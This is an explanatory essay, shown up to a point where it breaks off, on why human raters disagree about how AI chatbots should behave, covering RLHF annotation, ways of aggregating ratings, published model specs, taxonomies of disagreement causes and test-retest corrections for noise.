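# Why people disagree about how AI should behave, and what the cause implies for whose judgment counts

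## How judgments about AI behaviour are collected and combined

Developers of AI systems rely on human judgment to decide how those systems should behave. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, and without further training it reproduces whatever that writing contains, including abuse and bad advice. To change its behaviour, developers collect people's opinions of its answers or write rules for it, and usually do both. The people involved often disagree, and developers mostly settle this by treating the answer with the most votes as correct or by using the average score to represent everyone. These methods suit some kinds of disagreement and handle others badly, so the cause of a disagreement matters when deciding whether to use them.

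Suppose a developer asks one hundred people whether it is acceptable for a chatbot to tell an anonymous user the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller. Seventy say yes and thirty say no. Each of the hundred is a rater, a person (or sometimes a model) whose judgment of an AI output is recorded. The stakeholders, a much larger group, are everyone who uses the chatbot, is affected by it or has authority over it. Aggregation is the process of combining the hundred answers into a single verdict, which would be "acceptable" under a majority vote. Whether that verdict is right depends on why thirty people said no.

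### Ratings and preferences

The simplest question for a rater is whether a particular output is acceptable. *SimBench* (2025) describes a real example similar to the painkiller case, the DICES-990 dataset. In it, 173 raters from the United States and India read conversations between a person and a chatbot and judged whether the last reply was unsafe for any reason. They could answer yes, no or unsure, and each question received about 72 answers on average.

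For training, developers more often ask raters which of several answers is best. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the dominant method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into four steps. First, raters rank outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, where several raters have ranked the same outputs, the developer merges their rankings. Third, the developer uses the results to train a reward model, a second program that can score any output the chatbot could produce, including the vast majority that no rater will see. Fourth, the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the raters' comparisons.

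Reward models commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores. Suppose A gives the painkiller dose, B politely refuses, and seventy of the hundred raters prefer A. If the developer trains on all hundred ratings, the best-fitting scores differ by ln(70/30), or about 0.85, which preserves the size of the minority. If the developer takes a majority vote first, the data contain only a win for A, so the size of the minority is lost and training pushes the two scores as far apart as the rest of the data allow. In either case, the training data don't include the reasons thirty raters preferred the refusal.

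### Who gives the judgments

Most raters are paid workers whom developers hire through labelling firms or online platforms. Their instructions vary a great deal, which changes what a disagreement means. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) built its dataset by asking 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to state preferences according to their own opinion, with no external rubric. OpenAI took roughly the opposite approach in 2022 with InstructGPT, an early product of RLHF. Coyne recounts that its researchers openly said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room and used 75 per cent agreement with themselves as a soft cut-off for choosing raters. A rater who disagreed with them was therefore making a mistake by the project's own standard, whereas a dissenting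 rater in the 2025 project was reporting a view.

Researchers turn to experts when a subject requires training. For example, six clinicians rated how chatbots handled suicidal users for *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026). In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on rating projects. Most saw experts as the gold standard but said that cost and time made it hard to use them regularly. Users and the wider public contribute mainly to general rules, through feedback forms, published criticism and occasional public consultations.

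### From many answers to one

Majority vote is the most common baseline for combining labels, according to *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026). A typical case is *GrandGuard* (2026), a study of the risks chatbots pose to elderly people. Twenty participants judged each prompt or reply safe or unsafe, and the majority's choice became the label.

A respectable argument for taking the majority's judgment goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. If a question has a correct answer, and each rater finds it more often than not, independently of the others, then the majority is more reliable than any single rater. If three raters are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 78 per cent of the time. If 101 raters are each right only 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. Some evidence fits the theory. In *Do We Still Need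 Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert labelled 120 TikTok items for hate speech without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3 per cent of the items, and on 96.3 per cent of those where the crowd had been unanimous.

But Condorcet's argument requires a correct answer and independent mistakes, and a vote doesn't show whether either condition holds. If thirty raters have noticed something that seventy have missed, or care about something else, majority voting discards their judgments. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models' labels matched a human majority better than they matched individual humans, but warns that the better match need not mean greater accuracy, since a majority can override defensible minority readings.

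Averaging keeps more information than voting, because a developer can record "70 per cent acceptable" instead of just "acceptable". Coyne argues that the choice between the two depends on the raters' role. If they stand in for the designers, their disagreement is mostly statistical noise and a single verdict is enough. If they are there to show what a community thinks, the percentage is the finding, and a yes-or-no label discards it. If they have some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public, the method of counting becomes a question of fairness, with majority rule as the usual starting point. A developer who picks a method of aggregation therefore assumes something about why the raters disagree, even if no one has checked that assumption.

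The third common method is to let an expert overrule the crowd. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, tried it on chatbot answers to medical questions. First-pass raters (medical professionals, students and AI researchers) looked for factual errors, a language model looked for more, and medical experts then reviewed 834 contested passages. In about 70 per cent of the comparisons, the first-pass rater had found no error where the expert found one. That figure would be lower for ordinary text, because these passages were included only if there was already some sign of an error. The experts also disagreed with each other on 22 of the 114 passages that two of them reviewed.

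Researchers usually judge a set of ratings by its inter-rater agreement, which is how often different people give the same answer to the same question. The raw percentage can mislead, because people who nearly always give the same answer will often match by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a popular measure that corrects for this, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Cecil and Freedman's medical experts agreed on 81 per cent of the passages that two of them saw, but they answered "error" so often that random matching would have produced disagreement on only about 20 per cent of passages. The observed disagreement was 19 per cent, which gives an alpha of 0.05.

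A high reliability figure can also hide serious disagreement. The six clinicians who rated replies to suicidal users reached a reliability of 0.77, but their most common disagreement, 27.5 per cent of the 229, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". Harvey and colleagues point out that raters can also agree and be wrong, because they can all misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

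Outsiders often cannot tell how a published label was produced. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 rating tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers gave the number of rated items for 86 per cent of tasks but released the raters' guidelines for only 34 per cent, and they often left out how the researchers resolved disagreements.

### Behaviour policies

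Rating individual answers is a slow way to govern a system that millions of people use, and developers also write behaviour policies, which set out how a system should act. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (2026) that developers around the world have begun to publish these policies, with little independent guidance on how to write them. A policy can be used directly in training. In constitutional AI, a language model ranks outputs according to written principles, a task that human raters would otherwise do, so much of the human judgment goes into choosing the principles instead of rating individual answers. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes the policy for its model Claude as a crucial part of training.

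OpenAI's policy, the Model Spec, took its current form on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI organises it around five values: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm to a minimum, being honest and open about what the model does, supporting human agency, and acting with care. Most of the rules are defaults that users and the businesses building on the model can change, and firm limits apply only where people need protection, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's staff write the text. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final version, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In the same essay, OpenAI concedes that models often work where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which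 everyone can agree".

Two people can accept every word of a document like OpenAI's Model Spec and still disagree about whether a model should tell a stranger the painkiller dose. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that minimising harm includes taking account of the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The first value gives some reason to withhold the dose, and the second gives a reason to state it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that few people would object to any of the five values, but that the values frequently conflict, and many of the new worked examples have such obvious answers that they give little help with hard cases.

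### One count, several causes

Each row below is a complete explanation of the same invented result, seventy for and thirty against.

| Cause | How it could produce the split | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | All hundred people are in two minds, and each would accept the answer on seven days out of ten. | Ask the same people again |
| Misread instructions | The instructions limit the question to healthy adults, and thirty people overlooked that line. | Point out the line and repeat the question |
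| Unclear rule | The developer's policy bans "medical advice", and thirty people think a figure from the side of the packet counts as advice. | Rewrite the rule |
| Different beliefs about harm | Thirty people expect the figure to help users plan an overdose, and seventy expect it mainly to prevent accidents. | Find out what users do with the figure |
| Different moral priorities | Everyone expects the same few deliberate overdoses and the same larger number of prevented accidents, but thirty people think a chatbot must never contribute to the former. | Decide whose judgment counts, and by what procedure |
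| Different laws | Thirty people live where the law (an invented one) reserves dosing advice for doctors and pharmacists. | Apply different rules in different places |
| Missing people | The sample includes nobody who has survived an overdose, and with such people in it the split might have been even. | Find them and ask them |

The count gives no reason to favour one row over another. Neither does the usual statistic, because two of the hundred raters, picked at random, give the same answer 58 per cent of the time in every row. The rows differ in who the raters were, how they understood the question, what they expected to happen, and whether they would answer the same way next week, none of which is recorded in a tally.

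Studies of real disagreements have found different causes. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic online comments, annotators reviewed their own disagreements. They had at first given identical answers on between 34 and 82 per cent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside answers that were different but equally correct, agreement was at least 72 per cent on every question. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), raters of mental-health chatbots differed consistently and in one direction. When scoring how well replies kept professional boundaries, one expert gave 92 per cent of them a 2, while another spread the scores over 3, 4 and 5. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of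 prompts, so the result of a vote can depend on people whose answers may not express a settled view.

A remedy for one cause of disagreement often doesn't work on another. Hiring more raters reduces the effect of noise, but if ten people split seven to three over an ambiguous rule, a thousand will probably split about 700 to 300. A pharmacologist can correct a false belief about overdoses but has no special claim to decide how much preventing an accident is worth. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated all low agreement as rater error, and so rejected large numbers of workers and refused to pay them. Such widespread disagreement more likely meant that the instructions were ambiguous or the material left the question open, in which case new workers would have disagreed too.

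A single disagreement can also have several causes. Perhaps twelve of the thirty overlooked a line in the instructions and would otherwise accept the answer, ten think the dose is dangerous information, and eight live under the stricter law. Correcting the misreading would move the count to 82 against 18. That larger majority would still not justify ignoring the eight, because their objection holds in their own country however many people elsewhere disagree.

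## The causes of disagreement that researchers distinguish

Researchers have published several lists of reasons why raters disagree. Most come from language technology, where people label text to train programs, and each list suits a particular task. Together they cover five of the seven causes that could explain the painkiller vote: noise, error, unclear rules, factual disagreement and moral disagreement. They leave out the other two, conflicts of authority and people whom nobody asked.

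### From noise to information

For decades, researchers mostly took disagreement between raters as a sign of bad work. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, challenged this view with examples from medical texts, where crowd workers had to name the relation between two terms. The workers all agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about a sentence on the wartime use of DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were scarce, which implies that antibiotics treat the disease but doesn't state it. Because the workers disagreed about the vaguer sentence, Aroyo and Welty called disagreement "not noise but signal". Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, coined the term "human label variation" for differences between plausible answers, as opposed to slips of attention. Plank avoids the word "disagreement"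 because it implies that the answers cannot all be right. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further and argue that developers should preserve this variation for its own sake, because it reflects the diversity of human values.

Common practice has changed less than the theory. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and criticises statistical methods that still mistake differences of opinion for error. But a developer who treats all disagreement as information, and so keeps every dissenting rating, also keeps the ratings that were slips. Plank acknowledges that researchers have largely overlooked how to tell genuine disagreement from slips.

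### Five sources and their remedies

Harvey and colleagues offer the most practical list of causes, because they pair each one with a remedy. They interviewed ten researchers and reviewed 132 publications from 1972 to 2026 on the quality of ratings. All ten interviewees worked in North America, half of them on legal material and most of the others on education, so the list doesn't come from people who were setting rules for chatbots. It still applies fairly well to the painkiller question.

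The first source is error, when a rater did not follow the instructions, perhaps by overlooking the line about healthy adults. The team can retrain such raters, give them feedback or remove them. Ambiguity means that the instructions contain too little information to settle the answer, as when they ban "medical advice" without defining it. The team can improve the instructions or revise the set of possible answers. Impossibility means that the material being rated lacks the information needed, as when the answer depends on the user's age and the conversation gives no clue to it. The team can process the data again, for instance to restore missing context, or drop the item.

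Subjectivity means that the answer depends on the rater's own values, beliefs, opinions or assumptions. Harvey and colleagues recommend better instructions or a revised set of answers, as they do for ambiguity. The last source of disagreement, annotator identity, concerns who is answering. A language model is the wrong kind of respondent for a survey of human preferences, so the team should filter it out, however sensible its answers look.

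Harvey and colleagues also suggest two tests. Giving raters the option "this cannot be judged" helps separate impossibility from ambiguity, and asking the same rater again later helps separate ambiguity from subjectivity. The second test seems weaker, because a rater who has settled on one reading of "medical advice" will probably give the same answer next month, and so will a rater with a firm moral view. Asking again is better suited to finding random slips, a use they also mention.

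Teams can make subjective labels consistent by telling raters which view to take, but this creates a problem for anyone setting a behaviour policy. Aroyo and Welty warn that increasingly precise guidelines remove disagreement without improving quality, because they force people into choices they may not believe in. They cite guidelines from 2002 under which the sentence "Monica Lewinsky came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" counted as placing her in the capital. A developer could likewise instruct all one hundred raters to accept answers that state the dose. The data would then no longer show that thirty of them object to such answers.

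### Where the variation arises, and whether it is random

Xu and Jurgens (2026) surveyed 117 papers in *Beyond Consensus* to help researchers build models that predict how different people will rate the same item. They sort the sources of disagreement by origin. Data factors include ambiguous language and missing context. Task factors include unclear guidelines, the rating scale, the order of the items and the screen design. Annotator factors include moral values, personality, social group and inconsistent rating.

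In 2015, Aroyo and Welty similarly divided the causes into ambiguity in the task, ambiguity in the input and the rater's attitude. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) illustrates the first two. The task is ambiguous if a rater could label Berlin as either a place or an organisation in a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", and clearer guidelines would settle which label to use. The input is ambiguous if a comment contains a slur that its targets have reclaimed, because the rater needs to know who wrote the comment and guidelines can't provide that information.

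Xu and Jurgens also distinguish systematic from random variation. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) defines systematic disagreement as the result of consistent influences, such as ambiguous instructions or a rater's stable biases, and random disagreement as the result of temporary ones, such as fatigue. Fatigue and a firm moral objection are both annotator factors, but only a rater with the moral objection will reliably object again. Xu and Jurgens care about the difference because a model can learn systematic patterns but not random ones. The difference also matters for policy, because a random answer is poor evidence of what the rater thinks.

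The causes researchers list depend partly on the material they study. Xu and Jurgens note that a 2021 survey by Uma and colleagues derived its causes from six datasets, mostly on objective tasks such as tagging parts of speech, and explicitly set subjectivity aside. A developer who used that list would have no category for moral objections. Sandri and colleagues, who studied offensive language in 2023, listed sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found that subjectivity dominated. Chew, Eckman and colleagues, who aim to model labelling statistically in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), name ambiguous items, divergent interpretations and simple mistakes.

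### Ten reasons for preferring different answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the subject of AI behaviour. It examines disagreements over real chatbot answers in two existing datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, and four raters chose which answer they preferred in each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, so the difference between the two scores shows a rater's preference. Setting aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, Zhang and colleagues found that raters favoured different answers in 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs.

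They read 100 of these disagreements from each dataset and developed ten categories, grouped into four classes. Each percentage is the share of disagreements in which that category played a part.

| Class | What the raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | How to interpret an underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
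| Response style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Whether the chatbot was capable of the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken text in an answer | 14% | 24% |

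Each column adds up to about 160 per cent, so the average disagreement fell into about 1.6 categories. To test the scheme, three of the authors separately sorted 50 new cases from each dataset. Their agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which both correct for chance. Kappa, which counted only identical sets of categories as a match, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Alpha, which gave some credit for partly overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. Even people who had helped to design the categories disagreed fairly often about which ones applied.

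Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' errors, since more than 75 per cent involved factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified request. Xu and colleagues cite the study as showing that annotation error alone explains fewer than 25 per cent of cases. I give that figure less weight than they do.

The "errors" class in the table covers faults in the chatbot's answers, which some raters missed or thought less serious than others did. No category covers a rater who clicked the wrong button or would have answered differently the next day. The team collected no new ratings, so it could not ask raters for their reasons or repeat the question. If one answer is much longer than the other, length is a plausible explanation for a disagreement whether or not it influenced the raters. The study shows that most disagreements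 have a possible explanation other than rater error, but it does not measure how often raters made errors.

The mix of causes also depends on which conversations researchers examine. Choices between complying and refusing account for only 4 or 5 per cent of the disagreements in the table. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict which requests would divide people, and used it to find the 50 most divisive in WildBench, a test made from real users' requests. Of those 50, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and 8 were underspecified. The mix that matters for writing safety rules is likely to be closer to the WildBench sample, in which differences of taste explain less of the disagreement.

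### What lists made for labelling leave out

The lists of causes don't include disputes over authority because a labelling project has an owner, who writes the instructions, hires the raters and decides what counts as a good answer. The raters may dislike the instructions, but they don't claim a right to set them. Disputes over authority do arise when a chatbot serves the public, since a regulator, a hospital and a parent may each claim the final say about the painkiller answer.

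Ratings cannot settle such a claim. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) shows that when an AI system recommends one option to a whole group, two established ways of combining the same ratings can lead to different choices. Someone has to pick the method, and the ratings don't show who should. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to report who defines a safety limit and whether it suppresses some populations' views more than others'. It adds that when the stakes are high, such limits may need public or institutional justification as well as good predictive performance.

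The lists also explain only differences between answers that somebody gave. Harvey and colleagues' category of annotator identity comes closest to the problem of missing people, but its remedy removes unsuitable raters and cannot add absent ones. All the HelpSteer2 raters lived in the United States, so sorting their disagreements would not reveal an objection common only in India. Munir and colleagues observe that projects often choose raters partly for their record of agreeing with others, which can exclude dissenters before the rating begins. If everyone who would object is absent, the remaining raters agree and there is no disagreement to classify.

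### The seven causes

Adding these two omissions to the published lists, and dividing some of their broader categories, gives seven causes.

| Cause | Definition | Nearest category in the labelling lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | Random variation that makes the same person answer the same question differently on different occasions | Random variation |
| Error | A judgment that fails a standard the rater accepts or had instructions to apply | Error |
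| Unclear rule | A policy or instruction whose wording leaves open how to judge a case | Ambiguity, underspecified request |
| Factual disagreement | Disagreement about what is true or likely, including what an AI output will cause | Impossibility, part of subjectivity |
| Moral disagreement | Disagreement about what matters or how much, which remains when the parties agree on the facts and the wording | Part of subjectivity |
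| Conflicting jurisdictions | Bodies with authority over different people, places or subjects set incompatible rules | None |
| Missing representation | The absence or under-sampling of people whose judgment the developer should have collected | None, though annotator identity is related |

What Harvey and colleagues call "error" includes both noise and error as this table defines them. Their interviewees blamed some mistakes on fatigue and others on shortcuts, such as judging the mood of a text from its keywords. Asking the same person again would expose mistakes caused by fatigue, because they vary from day to day, but not mistakes caused by a shortcut, which recur every time.

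Subjectivity also needs to be divided, because it covers both beliefs and values, and evidence about what users do with the painkiller figure can correct only the beliefs. *Why They Disagree* (2025) offers some support for this division. It used language models to extract arguments from debates about the risks of AI, and grouped them by the chain of events each speaker predicted, whether or not the speaker welcomed the outcome. People's predictions can therefore be recorded separately from how they value the outcomes.

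Disagreements attributed to impossibility mostly count as factual. When a conversation doesn't reveal who is asking, one rater may picture a worried parent and another a suicidal teenager, so they disagree about a fact that the record doesn't settle. Differences of taste over length and format are harder to place in the table. They are disagreements about what matters, but calling them moral would be a stretch, and a chatbot can usually adapt its style to each user without a common rule.

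Disagreement over a real request can have several causes at once, as it might in the painkiller vote. One MultiPref request asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejects the idea and the other lists some methods, and Zhang and colleagues use the pair to illustrate disagreement about safety. Some raters may have pictured a beating and others a tug on the lead. They may also disagree about whether physical punishment works, or about how much an animal's distress matters if it does, and animal-cruelty laws differ from place to place. The label "safety" is accurate, but a developer can't tell from it which of these differences to address.

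Causes can also interact within one person's judgment. Xu and Jurgens warn that data, task and annotator factors sometimes cannot be separated cleanly, partly because people with different backgrounds may resolve the same ambiguity differently. A rater who believes that adults should manage their own medicines may read "medical advice" narrowly because of that belief. If the developer rewrites the rule to allow any figure printed on the packet, some of the thirty objectors will be satisfied, but others will object to the rule itself, revealing a moral disagreement that was not visible before.

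## Random inconsistency and how repeated questions reveal it

Some of the thirty people who rejected the painkiller answer might accept it if the developer asked them again next week, and some of the seventy who accepted it might reject it. To find out how many, the developer can ask the same hundred people again after a gap, without telling them anything new. This measures their test-retest agreement, which is how often people give the same answer both times. The developer then compares how often people disagree with themselves with how often they disagree with each other.

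The extreme results are easy to interpret, but those in between take some arithmetic. If nobody's answer changes when the question is repeated, noise explains none of the split. If people contradict their own earlier answers as often as two people picked at random disagree with each other, which is 42 per cent of the time, there may be no lasting difference between any of them.

The test only works if nothing relevant happens between the two rounds. The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* gives the example of a fingerprint analyst who calls a print a match on one occasion and inconclusive on another. The change is noise if the analyst had only the print both times, but not if the analyst heard about ballistics evidence in between. A widely reported overdose between the two rounds would spoil the painkiller test in the same way.

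### Which kinds of noise are random

In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Kahneman and his coauthors, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, define noise as unwanted variation in judgments of the same problem. They divide it into three types, and strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives an example of each. Level noise is a difference between people's average judgments, as when some judges sentence all bank robbers more harshly than others do. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases, as when underwriters price the same insurance policy differently. Occasion noise is variation within one person's judgments, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

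Only occasion noise, such as the effect of a rater's mood, is random. A rater who calls almost every chatbot answer unsafe contributes level noise, and will be just as severe next month. A rater who is relaxed about most subjects but strict about medicines contributes pattern noise, and will probably still be strict about them next month. But a single round of ratings can't distinguish that rater from one who happened to be in a strict mood when answering a question about painkillers, so pattern noise looks larger than it is until someone repeats the questions.

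Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein had a good reason to call all three noise. An insurer wants one price for a policy, and a customer shouldn't pay more because a different underwriter picked up the file. But nobody has established that the painkiller question has one right answer, and a rater's consistent severity may be a moral view. Calling it noise would treat that view as an error before anyone has shown it to be one.

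Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating relates to the employee's performance and that the rest is noise, which includes lasting differences between managers as well as their moods. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein tentatively think that occasion noise, the random part, is often only a small share of the total noise. If the same is true of judgments about AI, averaging away the random part will leave most disagreements in place.

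### From 70/30 to 75/25

Suppose each of the hundred people has a stable view, meaning the answer they would give most often, and a 0.1 probability of giving the opposite answer on any given day. One person's answers on two days differ when exactly one of them goes against their stable view, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of the time. Two different people disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent of the time.

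Let d be the share of pairs whose stable views are opposed. Two people with the same stable view still give different answers 18 per cent of the time, because of flips. Two people with opposite stable views give different answers the other 82 per cent of the time. So:

0.42 = 0.18(1 − d) + 0.82d

This gives d = 0.24 / 0.64 = 0.375. If q is the share of people whose stable answer is yes, then 2q(1 − q) = 0.375, so q = 0.75 and the underlying split is 75 to 25. As a check, 90 per cent of the 75 and 10 per cent of the 25 say yes on the day, which makes 67.5 + 2.5 = 70.

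Noise pulls the count towards an even split because more people leave the larger group by chance than join it. Asking more people doesn't correct this, since ten thousand people with the same habits would still divide about 70/30. That result would fall short for a developer who wanted three-quarters support before allowing an answer by default.

The developer observes the retest disagreement, r, and has to calculate the flip rate, f, from it. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) derives the formula f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2, which gives a flip rate of 10 per cent when retest disagreement is 18 per cent. For a question with two answers, the paper then corrects the observed share, p, to (p − f) / (1 − 2f). At that flip rate, an observed share of 70 per cent becomes 75 per cent.

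The calculation assumes that everyone flips equally often and in both directions. Each row below describes a hundred people who would, on average, split 70/30 in both rounds and contradict themselves 18 per cent of the time.

| Who changes their answers | Stable yes | Stable no | No stable view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone, one time in ten | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Only 36 people, who answer as if tossing a coin | 52 | 12 | 36 |
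| Only the objectors, three times in ten | 57 | 43 | 0 |

Two rounds of answers can't distinguish these groups, even though one has 12 firm objectors and another has 43 people who usually object. More rounds can reveal the difference. After ten, most of the coin-tossers would have said yes about five times, which would make them stand out.

The calculation also assumes that random errors are independent between rounds and between people. People who remember their first answer may simply repeat it, which makes them look steadier than they are. If the whole group sees the same alarming news story on the day of the second round, their answers will flip in the same direction, and the developer may mistake a shared mood for a change of view.

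### What repeated questions have shown

Few researchers collect the data for this test. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched a repository of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported how often raters agreed with themselves. That is very few, even allowing for the many papers to which the measure was irrelevant. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation. Among those that stated or implied the interval between repeated questions, most repeated the question in the same session, when raters could easily remember their first answer. Two of the 56 tested the effect of the interval, and both found that raters were less consistent when it was longer.

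Gordon and colleagues wanted to know how well a toxic-comment detector could do if judged by whether individual people agreed with it. Their largest dataset contained 1.8 million comments, each rated by four to ten people, and included 100,696 repeated ratings. Since few people had rated the same comment more than twice, they pooled comments that had divided raters to a similar degree. Where between 55 and 60 per cent of raters had called a comment toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1 per cent of the time, which implies a flip rate of 0.176. Correcting for that rate turns a 60/40 split into about 65/35.

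Across the whole dataset, the average flip rate was 0.122. On comments that most raters called toxic, 71.0 per cent of individual ratings matched the majority before the correction and 77.4 per cent after it. Noise therefore accounted for a little over a fifth of the dissent on these comments. In a second dataset, of web pages rated for adult content, the correction raised agreement with the majority only from 79.1 to 79.5 per cent.

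To check the method, they found 2,662 cases in which someone had rated the same comment at least three times, and treated that person's most common answer as their stable view. Using one rating per person, the correction closed only 27.4 per cent of the gap between accuracy measured from single ratings and accuracy measured from stable views. I would therefore treat a corrected split such as 75/25 as an estimate with a wide margin of error.

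Abercrombie and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that found more noise. Sixteen people labelled 50 items in each of four tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. The items came from existing datasets, and the original raters had disagreed about all of them. On average, people agreed with themselves 74.2 per cent of the time and with each other 66.7 per cent of the time. When judging whether posts were offensive, they contradicted themselves on 25.6 per cent of items and each other on 31.7 per cent. Applying the calculation above to those two averages suggests that only about one pair in eight held opposite stable views. This figure is rough because the experiment used only sixteen people and hand-picked posts, but a developer who saw only the 31.7 per cent would have badly overestimated the lasting disagreement.

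They also hoped that comparing the two kinds of agreement would reveal why people disagree. If people answer consistently but differ from each other, the item should be subjective. If they also change their own answers, the item should be ambiguous or difficult, or the work careless. Two researchers labelled each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their labels had no significant relationship with the agreement figures. The two often disagreed about the labels, so the theory may be sound even though this test didn't support it. For now, repeated questions can show that a difference is stable, but not what causes it or who is right. Harvey and colleagues distinguish reliability (whether a measurement can be repeated) from validity (whether it is correct), and a retest measures only reliability.

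### Repeating moral questions

Moral judgments might be steadier than judgments about offensive posts, since people often regard their values as part of who they are. The most relevant evidence comes from studies that asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. In one of these studies, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six cases, but shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their details to make the repeats harder to recognise.

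In their second and larger study, which analysed 52 people's choices, participants picked their usual patient more than 99 per cent of the time in the three cases on which nearly everyone agreed, but between 86 and 88 per cent of the time in the three contested cases. Accidental clicks explain little of this inconsistency, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time. Boerstler and colleagues also cite earlier work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which between 8 and 20 per cent of people reversed their judgment on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

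One contested case divided participants almost evenly, 52.9 to 47.1 per cent, and their answers matched their own usual choice 86.4 per cent of the time. If everyone had the same flip rate of 0.136, the stable split would be about 54 to 46, so the near-tie came mostly from people with opposite lasting preferences and very little from indecision. But the assumption of equal flip rates was plainly false, because fifteen participants chose the same patient every time, while four chose their usual patient less than 60 per cent of the time.

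A second analysis in the same study probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then used the models to predict choices in every possible case. Models of the same person in different sessions agreed on 79.6 per cent of cases, only slightly more than the 73.4 per cent for models of different people. But even an invented participant who followed fixed rules perfectly scored only 88.6 per cent, because 60 answers are too few to recover the rules exactly. The models used to compare different people were also less error-prone, because they were trained on all of each person's sessions.

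*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, had similar results. It analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average they changed their answers to repeated kidney questions between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and did so more often when the case involved more trade-offs. People who weighed more of the patients' characteristics were also less consistent. Keswani and colleagues conclude from such patterns that the changes are not just noise.

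I don't think that follows. Suppose a person's concern for time spent on the waiting list varies slightly from day to day, for no reason. This variation will often reverse a close decision but never an easy one. A researcher could then predict which questions would produce changed answers, but the variation is still noise because the researcher couldn't predict the answer on any given day.

### People who are torn, and people who have learned

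A better objection is that a person can change their answer without being careless or confused. A rater may want to prevent overdoses and also believe that adults are entitled to a fact printed on the packet. If both concerns are strong, that rater may say yes on Monday and no on Friday, though their values haven't changed.

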